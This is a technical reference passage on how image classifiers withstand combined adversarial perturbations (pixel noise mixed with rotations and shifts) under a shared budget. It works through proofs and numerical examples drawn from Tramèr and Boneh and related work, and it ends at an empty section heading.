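# Robustness of Classifiers to Combined Perturbations under a Shared Budget

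## Perturbation types, budgets and three ways to combine attacks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that somebody has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although a person sees the same thing as before. Most research studies whether a classifier withstands every change of a single kind, such as faint pixel noise or a small rotation, up to a certain size. But an attacker can combine kinds of change, and a classifier that withstands noise and rotations separately may fail on an image with a little of each. Whether this can happen depends on which kinds the attacker combines, the shape of the classifier, and how much of each change the attacker may use at once.

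*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) gives two conditions for an adversarial example x′ of an image x: the classifier labels x′ differently from x, and x′ looks similar to x. The second condition is hard to define because nobody has a formula for human perception. Researchers therefore usually fix in advance a set S of changes that the attacker may make, an approach that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) sets out in general form. S is called a perturbation set, and the number that fixes its size, such as a noise radius or a maximum angle, is its budget.

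### Pixel noise and rotations

Pixel noise is a vector r that the attacker adds to the image, with one entry for each pixel value; pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The three common types differ in how they measure the size of r:

- l_inf noise: no single entry may exceed ε, so max |r_i| ≤ ε.
- l_1 noise: the changes may add up to at most ε, so Σ |r_i| ≤ ε.
- l_2 noise: the ordinary Euclidean length has the limit, so √(Σ r_i²) ≤ ε.

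All the noise vectors within such a limit form an l_p ball of radius ε.

Most of the experiments use two small data sets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels). Mądry and colleagues set the l_inf radius at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8/255, or 8 steps of the 0–255 colour scale, on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) kept 0.3 on MNIST but used a smaller radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. They also set radii for other norms: 10 for l_1 and 2 for l_2 on MNIST, and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l_1 on CIFAR-10.

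These radii are hard to compare. On MNIST, an l_1 budget of 10 lets the attacker turn at most ten black pixels white, and an l_2 budget of 2 allows at most four such changes. An l_inf budget of 0.3 is too small to turn a black pixel white, but it allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, a perturbation with an l_1 size of about 235. So neither the l_1 ball nor the l_inf ball contains the other.

The budgets also don't come from any measurement of human vision. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which sets a ceiling. Below that, researchers mostly follow convention. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, describes 8/255 as common in tests where the attacker has full access to the model. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects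 that a standard attack at this budget alters images so much that even simple algorithms detect the attack.

A rotation-translation (RT) attack turns the image by an angle θ about its centre and then shifts it by δu pixels in one direction and δv in the other. A pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre, lands at

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv,

and interpolation supplies the values where new positions fall between pixels. The limits that Engstrom and colleagues chose, and that later work has largely kept, are ±30° and ±3 pixels on both data sets; 3 pixels is about a tenth of the image's width. Such changes give a person no trouble, but they took a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93% accuracy to 3%. A noise budget does not cover them. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel turns some pixels from black all the way to white, which an l_inf radius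 of 0.3 forbids.

### Robust accuracy, certificates and margins

For a classifier f and a perturbation set S, the adversarial error is the share of inputs x, with true label y, on which at least one perturbation in S produces a mistake:

R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a rotation, "x + r" stands for the rotated image. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(f; S).

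That maximum is usually infeasible to compute for a neural network, so researchers run an attack, which searches for a damaging perturbation, and report the network's accuracy under it. This is only an upper bound on the accuracy against the strongest possible attack, and the bound can be very loose. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network kept 63% accuracy when they searched for bad rotations and shifts by following the gradient of the network's loss, but only 3% when they tried all 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles and 5 by 5 shifts. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack because evaluations in the field so often overestimated robustness.

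A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the classifier's output on a given input, so it covers all attacks within that set, including ones nobody has thought of. The share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Most robust networks owe their robustness to adversarial training, which means training on attacked versions of the training inputs. At each step an attack looks for the perturbation in S that raises the training loss L the most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues write this as a single problem:

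minimise over θ: E[ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ].

Their best CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran on it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust, and it trains the network only against perturbations in the set S that the trainer chose.

The theorems mostly concern a much simpler model, the linear classifier. It multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products and a constant b, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the total, so f(x) = sign(w·x + b). Its margin, y(w·x + b), is the score in favour of the correct label y, and the classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative. For a network with many classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The margin loss D(β) of a perturbation type is the largest fall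 in margin it can cause with a fraction β of its budget.

### Three adversaries

Suppose an attacker has two perturbation sets, S₁ and S₂. The union adversary picks one set for each input and uses its full budget, so the classifier's error rate under this attack is R(f; S₁ ∪ S₂). The adversary may add noise to one image and rotate the next, but it never does both to the same image.

The shared-budget adversary, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced under the name "affine adversary", splits its effort. Its perturbation set is

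S_shared = { r₁ followed by r₂ : r₁ in β·S₁, r₂ in (1−β)·S₂, for some β between 0 and 1 },

where β·S is the set S with its budget scaled down to a fraction β. The adversary chooses β afresh for each input.

Full-budget composition drops the split. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, define it for noise and RT attacks as

{ T(x; θ, δu, δv) + r : θ, δu and δv within their limits, max |r_i| ≤ ε },

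where T is the rotation and shift. In words, the attacker first moves the image anywhere the RT limits permit and then adds noise of the full radius on top.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a classifier has a margin of 1.0 on an image, and the attacker has a noise budget of 0.3 and a rotation budget of 30°. Using the full noise budget reduces the margin by 0.8, and using half of it reduces the margin by 0.4. Using the full rotation budget reduces the margin by 0.9, and using half of it reduces the margin by 0.7. Assume also that the noise and rotation reductions add up.

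| Adversary | Noise radius | Largest rotation | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, choosing noise | 0.3 | 0° | 0.2 |
| Union, choosing rotation | 0 | 30° | 0.1 |
| Shared budget, β = 1/2 | 0.15 | 15° | −0.1 |
| Full-budget composition | 0.3 | 30° | −0.7 |

The union adversary fails on this image and the other two succeed. The shared-budget adversary succeeds because the rotation does most of its damage in the first 15°. If half the rotation had reduced the margin by only half as much as the full rotation, 0.45, the even split would have left a margin of 0.15, and no other split would have done better than rotation alone. In general, the shared-budget adversary succeeds when the total margin loss D₁(β) + D₂(1−β) exceeds the margin for some β. The union adversary succeeds when D₁(1) or D₂(1) alone exceeds the margin, and full-budget composition succeeds when the sum D₁(1) + D₂(1) does.

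Each adversary in this order is at least as strong as the one before, whatever the classifier. With β at 1 or 0, the shared-budget adversary can do anything the union adversary can. And whatever fits within part of a budget also fits within all of it, so full-budget composition includes every split. Hence

R(union) ≤ R(shared budget) ≤ R(full-budget composition).

Measured error rates may not follow this order, because the search may be worse at finding a good mixture than a good single attack.

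When both sets are noise balls with p ≥ 1, the shared-budget set is the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains them both. This is because every point of the hull has the form βr₁ + (1−β)r₂, with r₁ from one ball and r₂ from the other. A linear classifier that is robust to both balls is also robust to the whole hull, but this is not guaranteed when one of the two attacks is geometric.

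Rowe and colleagues object to any shared budget. They argue that an attacker who can rotate an image by 30° has no reason to rotate it less because noise is added afterwards, and that adding the noise makes no visible difference to a person. This seems right as a description of real attackers, and practical tests often let each perturbation vary over its own full range. For example, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) combines rotations of up to 10° with contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4. But with a shared budget, we can tell whether the mixing itself does harm. When a combined attack does more harm than the union, the mixing must be responsible if the budget is shared, whereas a full-budget attack may do more harm simply because it is bigger.

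### What half a budget means

That argument requires a definition of a fraction of a budget. For noise, multiplying the radius by β shrinks each noise vector r to βr. Rotations don't scale this way, because averaging an image and its rotated copy pixel by pixel produces a double exposure rather than an image rotated half as far.

Scaling the RT budget therefore requires choosing which number to scale, and Tramèr and Boneh use two different ones. In their experiments, a fraction β of the budget allows shifts of up to 3β pixels and rotations of up to 30β degrees. Their theorems instead use a fraction β of N, the number of positions to which the attack can move a given feature. If shifts are limited to 3 whole pixels either way along each axis, N is 7 × 7 = 49, counting the original position. N falls to 25 with a limit of 2 pixels and to 9 with a limit of 1.

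An attacker with half of N = 49 gets 24.5 positions, almost all of the 25 within ±2 pixels, which is two thirds of the original ±3 limit. An attacker with half the pixel limit gets ±1.5 pixels, which leaves 9 whole-pixel positions. Because the number of positions grows roughly with the square of the pixel limit, scaling N gives the attacker more positions at every split. A theorem under one convention therefore does not necessarily predict the result of an experiment under the other.

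Neither convention measures how much harm a perturbation does. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network on a given image do not form one connected range. The network may misclassify the image at one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one, so halving the maximum angle can keep all of the angles that fool it or none of them.

### The two-class model

The theorems about mixtures with RT attacks and several of the theorems about noise assume a toy distribution from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strongly informative feature, x₀, equals y with probability p (e.g. 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features, x₁ to x_d, is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean yη and variance 1, where η is of order 1/√d.

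Take d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, since its mean is 0.03 and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, a third of its mean, and its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Now let an l_inf attacker shift every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 against the label. The weak features then have mean −0.03y, the same as in the other class, and the accuracy of the average drops below 1%. The strong feature x₀ only moves from 1 to 0.94. An l_1 attacker can flip x₀ from one value to the other with a budget of 2, but would need a budget of 10,000 × 0.06 = 600 to reverse all the weak features.

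Tramèr and Boneh use this to prove an impossibility result for the union adversary. The l_inf attack on an example of class +1 leaves x₀ indicating +1 and the weak features indicating −1. The l_1 attack on an example of class −1 produces the same distribution. Any answer that is right in the first case is wrong in the second, so a classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%, and their average is at most 50%. Mixtures are therefore interesting only at smaller budgets, where robustness to the union is possible.

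For RT attacks, the features are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, like pixels. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect, and a rotation or shift matters only because it can move x₀. In the model, the attack therefore swaps x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Rowe and colleagues call this a realistic abstraction of a rotation about the centre in which each new pixel takes the value of the nearest old one.

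The form of x₀ varies between theorems. Rowe and colleagues keep the value ±1. For their results on RT attacks, Tramèr and Boneh give x₀ a Gaussian distribution with mean y and variance 1/α², where α = η√d. They call this a technicality, but without it a non-linear classifier could find x₀ wherever the attack put it, because a value of exactly ±1 would stand out among continuous values. With α = 2, the sign of x₀ matches y about 97.7% of the time, as does the sign of the pooled weak features.

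With these settings (at least 200 weak features and N = 49), one classifier keeps its error below 10% against l_inf noise of 2η, and a different one does so against the RT attack. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that no single classifier can bring its average error over the two attacks below about 42.5%. The distribution is far simpler than real image data, and they only hypothesize that trained networks fail because they learn superficial statistics resembling its weak features.

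## Linear classifiers under two kinds of pixel noise

A linear classifier that withstands two kinds of pixel noise separately also withstands every split of the budget between them. Tramèr and Boneh prove this as Claim 3 of their paper. For a linear classifier f and two noise balls S₁ and S₂, which can differ in both norm and radius,

R(f; S₁ ∪ S₂) = R(f; S_shared).

The equality holds for any distribution of inputs, but a linear classifier can still have the same high error rate against both the union adversary and the shared-budget adversary.

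### The proof

Adding noise r to an input x with label y changes the margin by y(w·r). The attacker wants this change to be as negative as possible, so we call −y(w·r) the damage from r.

1. A shared-budget attack adds βr₁ + (1−β)r₂, with r₁ from S₁ and r₂ from S₂.
2. The classifier is linear, so the damage from the mixture is β times the damage from r₁ plus (1−β) times the damage from r₂.
3. That is a weighted average, which can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. So either r₁ or r₂, alone and at full size, does at least as much damage as the mixture.
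4. If the mixture fools the classifier, r₁ or r₂ alone must fool it too, and the union adversary may use either. The shared-budget adversary can in turn do anything the union adversary can, so the two succeed on exactly the same inputs, and their error rates are equal.

So an attacker who has found a successful mixture can always drop one part and scale up the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for two equally common classes, but the argument applies to each input separately, so class frequencies don't matter. The argument also extends to linear classifiers with more than two classes. If a mixture gives a wrong class j the highest score, step 3 applies to the difference between the scores of the correct class and class j, which is also a linear function.

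The result also has a geometric explanation. For p ≥ 1, the shared-budget set is the convex hull of the two balls. If both balls around x lie on the correct side of a linear classifier's flat boundary, their hull does too, because every half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) contains this argument for l_1 and l_inf balls. A linear function over the hull reaches its largest value at a point in one of the original balls, so the extra points in the hull don't help the attacker. A curved boundary could enter the hull without touching either ball, so the proof requires the classifier to be linear, at least near x.

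### How much margin each attack costs

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the worst damage exactly. Noise in an l_p ball of radius ε with p ≥ 1 can lower the margin by at most

D(1) = ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual of ‖·‖_p. The bound follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, and for each p some noise vector reaches it:

| Noise | Most damaging perturbation | Margin loss |
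|---|---|---|
| l_inf | moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction | ε Σ\|w_i\| |
| l_2 | moves each pixel in proportion to its weight | ε √(Σ w_i²) |
| l_1 | spends all of ε on the pixel with the largest weight | ε max \|w_i\| |

Each loss is proportional to ε, so a fraction β of the budget causes exactly a fraction β of the full-budget damage, D(β) = β·D(1). If the first kind of noise gets a fraction β of the budget and the second gets the rest, the total damage is therefore at most βD₁(1) + (1−β)D₂(1), the weighted average from the proof.

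Suppose a linear classifier on five pixels has weights w = (4, 1, 1, 1, 1), the radii are ε_inf = 0.5 and ε_1 = 1, and the input has a margin of 4.5. The l_inf attack moves all five pixels by 0.5 and reduces the margin by 0.5 × 8 = 4. The l_1 attack moves only the first pixel, by 1, and reduces the margin by 1 × 4 = 4. If the budget is split evenly, the l_1 part moves the first pixel by 0.5 and the l_inf part moves all five pixels by 0.25, and each part reduces the margin by 2. In general, giving a share β of the budget to one attack and 1−β to the other reduces the margin by 4β + 4(1−β) = 4, so the classifier keeps a margin of 0.5 under every split.

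An attacker who can use both budgets in full moves the first pixel by 1.5 and the others by 0.5. This lowers the margin by 6 + 2 = 8, to −3.5. So even in the simplest case, Claim 3 does not guarantee robustness to full-budget composition.

The two attacks are equally strong here only because of the chosen radii. If we lower ε_inf to 0.4, the l_inf attack reduces the margin by 3.2 and an even split reduces it by 3.6, while l_1 noise alone reduces it by 4. When one attack is stronger, the adversary does the most damage by using the whole budget on it.

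As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the l_p distance from an input to a linear boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖_q. In the example, l_inf noise would need a radius of 4.5/8 = 0.5625 to reach the boundary, and l_1 noise would need a radius of 4.5/4 = 1.125. Each budget is 8/9 of the required radius, so either attack at full budget moves the input 8/9 of the way to the boundary, and so does a mixture of the two.

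A linear classifier that is robust to l_1 and l_inf noise also has some robustness to l_2 noise. The sum of its squared weights is at most its largest absolute weight times the sum of its absolute weights. The loss from l_2 noise of radius √(ε_1·ε_inf) is therefore at most the geometric mean of the l_1 and l_inf losses, and so no more than the larger of them. With ε_1 = 12 and ε_inf = 8/255, this radius is about 0.61. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest l_2 ball that fits inside the union of the l_1 and l_inf balls has a radius of only about 0.22. This difference motivates the training method in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), which uses only l_1 and l_inf attacks. The paper's argument is exact for linear classifiers but only a rule of thumb for networks.

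### A general condition

The proof uses little that is specific to pixel noise. The more general condition below is this reference's own derivation, not a published theorem. Suppose that two perturbation types have margin losses D₁ and D₂ on some input, and that:

- the losses add, so a split lowers the margin by at most D₁(β) + D₂(1−β);
- a fraction of each budget does at most that fraction of the damage, so D₁(β) ≤ β·D₁(1) and D₂(β) ≤ β·D₂(1) for every β between 0 and 1.

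If the input's margin m is larger than both D₁(1) and D₂(1), then for every split

D₁(β) + D₂(1−β) ≤ βD₁(1) + (1−β)D₂(1) ≤ max(D₁(1), D₂(1)) < m.

So no split of the budget makes the classifier misclassify this input. Pixel noise on a linear classifier satisfies the second assumption with equality. The assumption fails for perturbations that cause most of their loss early in their range, such as a rotation that causes a loss of 0.7 in the first half of its range and 0.9 over the full range.

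A classifier can violate the condition and still withstand every split if its margin is large enough, or if the loss from one perturbation type grows slowly enough at small budgets to offset another type's rapid early growth. But no weaker condition on a single perturbation type would guarantee robustness to every split for all classifiers that withstand each type alone. Suppose D₁(β) > β·D₁(1) for some β. Pair this type with a second one whose loss is proportional to its budget and equal to D₁(1) at full budget, and suppose their losses add exactly. The split at β then reduces the margin by more than D₁(1), so some margins are large enough to withstand either attack alone but not the split.

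### Pixels have a limited range

Claim 3 assumes that a pixel can take any value, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.8 can rise by only 0.2. This matters a great deal for a large l_1 budget, because the formula puts the whole budget on one pixel. With the l_1 radius of 12 common on CIFAR-10, that pixel would have to move by 12.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derive the best l_1 attack that keeps pixels within their valid range. For a linear function, the attacker ranks the pixels by the absolute size of their weights, then pushes each in turn as far as it will go in the harmful direction until the budget runs out. For an image with random pixel values, they calculate that this attack changes more than 2ε pixels on average for realistic ε, or more than 24 at a radius of ε = 12.

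Croce and Hein also found that earlier l_1 attacks, including Tramèr and Boneh's, wasted part of the budget because they projected the perturbation onto the l_1 ball first and then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Croce and Hein's attack enforces both limits at once and adapts its step size. When both attacks had 100 steps, it left 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower than Tramèr and Boneh's did, though some of this difference may come from the step size.

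Croce and Hein study l_1 noise alone. When an attacker mixes it with l_inf noise, the limited range can break the guarantee of Claim 3, as the following example shows (this too is this reference's own computation). Take w = (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), ε_1 = 2 and ε_inf = 4/7, and suppose that each pixel can move by at most 1 in the harmful direction. The l_inf attack moves all five pixels by 4/7 and costs 4/7 × 7 = 4. The l_1 attack moves the first pixel by 1, which costs 3, and has to spend its other unit on pixels of weight 1, so it also costs 4. Splits cost more:

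| Share of budget on l_1 noise | l_1 radius | l_inf radius | Movement of first pixel | Total movement of other four | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 2.286 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.400 | 1 | 1.600 | 4.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.286 | 1 | 1.429 | 4.43 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 4.00 |

In the even split, the l_inf part moves every pixel by 2/7. The l_1 part then adds 5/7 to the first pixel, which brings that pixel to its limit, and adds the remaining 2/7 to another pixel. The exact loss is 31/7, or about 4.43. The worst split is 30% to 70%, and the loss exceeds 4 for every split that uses both kinds of noise. An input with a margin of 4.3 would withstand either attack alone but fail under the even split.

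The attacker uses the first half of the l_1 budget on the heavy pixel, which does 3 units of damage, and the second half adds only 1. Half the budget therefore does three quarters of the damage, and the condition D(β) ≤ β·D(1) fails. A range limit can raise D(β) above β·D(1) but never lower it below that, because the attacker can always shrink the best full-budget perturbation to a fraction β. The result stays within the valid range and does a fraction β of the damage.

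This effect arises because the shared-budget adversary is defined by scaling the radius, not the perturbation. Even for pixel noise, the two can give different results. With half the l_1 radius, the attacker can still move the first pixel by its full 1, whereas halving the full-budget perturbation would move it by only 0.5. Averaging two finished attacks would avoid the problem, because any weighted average of two valid perturbed images is also valid, and step 3 of the proof applies as before.

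The loss can be much larger at realistic image sizes. For example, a linear classifier on 784 pixels might have one weight of 323 and all others equal to 1, with every pixel again having room to move by 1. Under the MNIST budgets, ε_1 = 10 and ε_inf = 0.3, the l_1 attack lowers the margin by 332 and the l_inf attack by about the same amount. An attacker who puts 7% of the budget into l_1 noise and the rest into l_inf noise lowers it by about 535, or 61% more. These weights are contrived. A classifier with equal weights would lose no extra margin on such an image, because l_1 noise would have the same effect on every pixel.

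The guarantee still holds if every pixel has room to change by at least the larger of the two radii, because then no split of the budget can push a pixel past its limit. That is plausible for l_inf noise and small l_2 noise on mid-grey pixels, but impossible for an l_1 radius above 1. Tramèr and Boneh did not test whether the range limit contributes to the three-point gap they measured between the union and shared-budget adversaries on CIFAR-10.

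### Earlier results on norms and regularisation

The link between the attacker's norm and the classifier's weights predates the work on neural networks. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proved it for the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), summed over the training samples, plus a regulariser, which penalises the size of w. People usually justify the regulariser as a way to keep the classifier simple so that it works on new data.

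Xu and colleagues removed the penalty and added an adversary who may perturb the training samples, with a total budget c for the whole training set. If no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b)),

where ‖·‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbations. An ordinary SVM, which penalises the l_2 norm of w, is therefore already robust to l_2 noise. For l_1 noise the matching penalty is the largest weight, and for l_inf noise it is the sum of the absolute weights.

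Their proof closely resembles that of Claim 3, with training samples in place of perturbation types. The adversary may spend a fraction α_i of the budget on sample i, and the fractions add up to 1. The hinge loss on sample i rises by at most α_i·c‖w‖, so the total rises by at most c‖w‖ however the adversary divides the budget. The adversary can reach this bound by spending the whole budget on one sample that the classifier already gets wrong. Giving each of the m samples its own budget c, the counterpart of full-budget composition, could make the penalty up to m times as large, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative.

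When the classes are separable, the penalty c‖w‖ may overstate the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression on separable classes, l_inf adversarial training by gradient descent at any constant step size converges to a direction of w that maximises a robust version of the margin. This direction depends on the noise radius and differs from the one ordinary training reaches, so here too the choice of attack determines the shape of the weights.

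In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) applied the theory of Xu and colleagues to detecting spam and malicious PDF files. They trained SVMs with five different regularisers. For each task they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The attacker changed as few words or file keywords as possible, which is a form of l_1 attack. In both tasks, the SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. This fits the formula, because an l_1 attack of size ε can shift the classifier's score by up to ε times the largest weight, and the penalty spreads the weights evenly.

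But weights that resist noise in one norm can be vulnerable to noise in the dual norm. Suppose that one strong pixel always equals the label y and 20 weak pixels always equal 0.2y. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel, with weight 1, has a margin of 1 and withstands both l_1 and l_inf noise of any radius below 1. A classifier that uses only the weak pixels, with weight 0.25 each, also has a margin of 1. Its largest weight is 0.25, so it withstands l_1 noise up to a radius of 4, but its weights sum to 5, so l_inf noise of radius 0.2 can defeat it. Demontis and colleagues tested only l_1 and l_2 attacks, so their evidence for the trade-off between l_1 and l_inf is theoretical, though they found on an MNIST digit that the regularisers that worked best against l_1 noise were not those that worked best against l_2 noise.

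They also proposed an "octagonal" regulariser,

(1−ρ)Σ|w_i| + ρ max|w_i|,

with ρ between 0 and 1. Their aim was to get weights that are mostly zero, which makes a classifier cheaper to run, without giving up too much robustness to l_1 attacks. The expression has the same form as the margin loss from a fixed split, (1−β)ε_inf Σ|w_i| + βε_1 max|w_i|. By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, training with this penalty on non-separable data therefore amounts to defending against one fixed mixture of l_inf and l_1 noise. An adversary free to choose the split would call for a different penalty, the larger of ε_inf Σ|w_i| and ε_1 max|w_i|. Demontis and colleagues draw neither connection and define no mixed attack.

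A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper wrote that Demontis and colleagues had already investigated, for linear classifiers, both the trade-off between norms and the definition of affine attacks. The reviewer is right about the trade-off, which the published paper credits to Demontis and colleagues and to earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The reviewer seems mistaken about affine attacks. The octagonal regulariser comes close to describing a mixture, but the shared-budget adversary and the equality in Claim 3 appear to be Tramèr and Boneh's own.

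## Linear classifiers under a small geometric change plus pixel noise

When an attacker splits a budget between two kinds of pixel noise, a linear classifier loses nothing extra as long as its pixels have room to move. This guarantee disappears when the attacker mixes noise with a rotation or a shift. Tramèr and Boneh prove this as Theorem 4 of their paper, using the two-class model in which an RT attack swaps the strong feature x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. The theorem assumes that:

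- the classifier is linear, with positive weights and its largest weight on the strong feature, so w₀ > w_i > 0 for every weak feature i;
- x₀ has a Gaussian distribution with mean y and variance 1/α²;
- the noise is l_inf noise of some radius ε, and the RT budget N is greater than 2;
- a share β of the RT budget allows βN positions.

Under these assumptions,

R(f; S_inf ∪ S_RT) < R(f; S_shared).

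The inequality is strict, so every such classifier makes more mistakes against the shared-budget adversary than against the union adversary.

### A worked example

In this example, the classifier has four features, with weights w = (3, 1, 1, 1) and b = 0. The noise radius is ε = 0.5, and N = 4, so x₀ can stay in place or swap with any of the other three features. The input x = (0.9, −0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has label +1 and margin 2.7 − 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.3. Features in this model can be negative, unlike pixel values.

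Noise at full budget lowers every feature by 0.5, which reduces the margin by 0.5 × 6 = 3, to 0.3. The worst swap, of x₀ and x₁, changes the input to (−0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6) and also leaves a margin of 0.3. Either of the other two swaps reduces the margin by only 0.6. So the classifier withstands the union adversary on this input.

Half of the RT budget allows two positions, the original one and position 1. This is enough for the worst swap, which lowers the margin to 0.3. The attacker can then use half of the noise budget, a radius of 0.25, which lowers the margin by another 1.5 to −1.2, so the classifier makes a mistake.

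| Share of budget on the swap | Positions for x₀ | Noise radius | Loss from swap | Loss from noise | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A share of 25% is wasted because it leaves only one position, so x₀ cannot move. Any share from 50% to just under 90% fools the classifier.

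### The proof

Swapping x₀ with x_i changes the margin of an input with label +1 from w₀x₀ + w_i x_i + … to w₀x_i + w_i x₀ + …, so the swap costs

(w₀ − w_i)(x₀ − x_i).

Noise at full budget costs A = ε‖w‖₁. The proof constructs an input on which both attacks cost exactly A.

1. Number the positions in the order in which a growing budget reaches them. Suppose that position 1 has the smallest weight of all the positions within reach.
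2. Let x₁ be the smallest feature within reach, and set x₀ = x₁ + A/(w₀ − w₁). Swapping x₀ with x₁ then costs exactly A, and no other swap costs more.
3. Choose the features outside the attack's reach so that the margin is 1.1A. Noise alone leaves 0.1A, and so does the worst swap.
4. Now spend a share 2/N on the swap and the rest on noise. The total loss is A + (1 − 2/N)A, and the margin left is −(0.9 − 2/N)A. This is negative for every whole number N above 2.
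5. The shared-budget adversary can also copy anything the union adversary does, so it succeeds on all the same inputs and on this one as well.

The factor 1.1 is arbitrary, since any margin between A and (2 − 2/N)A would work. If N = 2, no such margin exists, because the only swap uses up the whole budget. If N = 49, the mixture can have an effect of up to 1.96A, almost twice that of either attack alone.

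But a single input has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so it can't raise the error rate. Tramèr and Boneh note only that x lies in the support of the distribution, so the argument must also cover the inputs near x. The margin after each attack is nonzero and changes continuously with the input, so each attack has the same outcome on every input close enough to x. In the example, changing each feature by less than 0.05 changes every margin by less than 0.3, so both single attacks still fail and the even split still succeeds. This region has positive probability under the Gaussian distribution, so the strict inequality follows.

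Several of the assumptions are unnecessary. Step 1 assumes that the smallest weight is at the nearest position, which may not be true on a real grid. We can drop this assumption by giving the other weak features within reach the same value as x₀, so that swapping x₀ with any of them has no effect. The largest weight also doesn't have to be w₀. If w₁ is larger, an input on which x₁ exceeds x₀ by the right amount loses A in the same way. The strong feature could keep its original values of ±1, because the weak features can take any value, which leaves enough freedom to build the input. The argument also works for l_1 or l_2 noise if A is the full loss from that noise.

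### Why part of the budget is enough

For a given input, the margin loss D(β) of the RT attack is the reduction in margin from the worst swap among the first βN positions, or zero if no swap reduces the margin. It is a step function of the budget that jumps when the attack reaches a position that allows a worse swap. In the example, D(β) is 0 below β = 1/2 and 3 from there on. At β = 1/2 it exceeds β·D(1), which is 1.5, so the condition D(β) ≤ β·D(1), which protects linear classifiers against mixtures of unclipped noise, fails here.

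Suppose the worst swap does damage R and needs a share β* of the budget, while noise using the full budget does damage A. Using the rest of the budget for noise after the swap brings the total damage to R + (1−β*)A. This is more than the swap does alone whenever β* is below 1, and more than noise does alone whenever R exceeds β*A. A swap that needs little of the budget can therefore be worth adding even if it does much less damage than the noise.

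This situation is common in the two-class model. If all the weak features have the same weight, the worst swap for an input with label +1 is with the lowest weak feature within reach, which is equally likely to be at any of the N−1 other positions. With N = 49, the attacker needs the last position for only one input in 48, and on average must reach about half of the positions to make the worst swap. Even when the lowest feature is out of reach, the attacker can usually find one nearly as low with a smaller budget. The table gives averages for x₀ = 1 and weak features with a mean close to zero.

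| Shift limit | Positions | Share of the 49 positions | Average lowest weak feature | Average loss, relative to ±3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 pixel | 9 | 18% | −1.42 | 75% |
| ±2 pixels | 25 | 51% | −1.95 | 91% |
| ±3 pixels | 49 | 100% | −2.23 | 100% |

### How large the gap is

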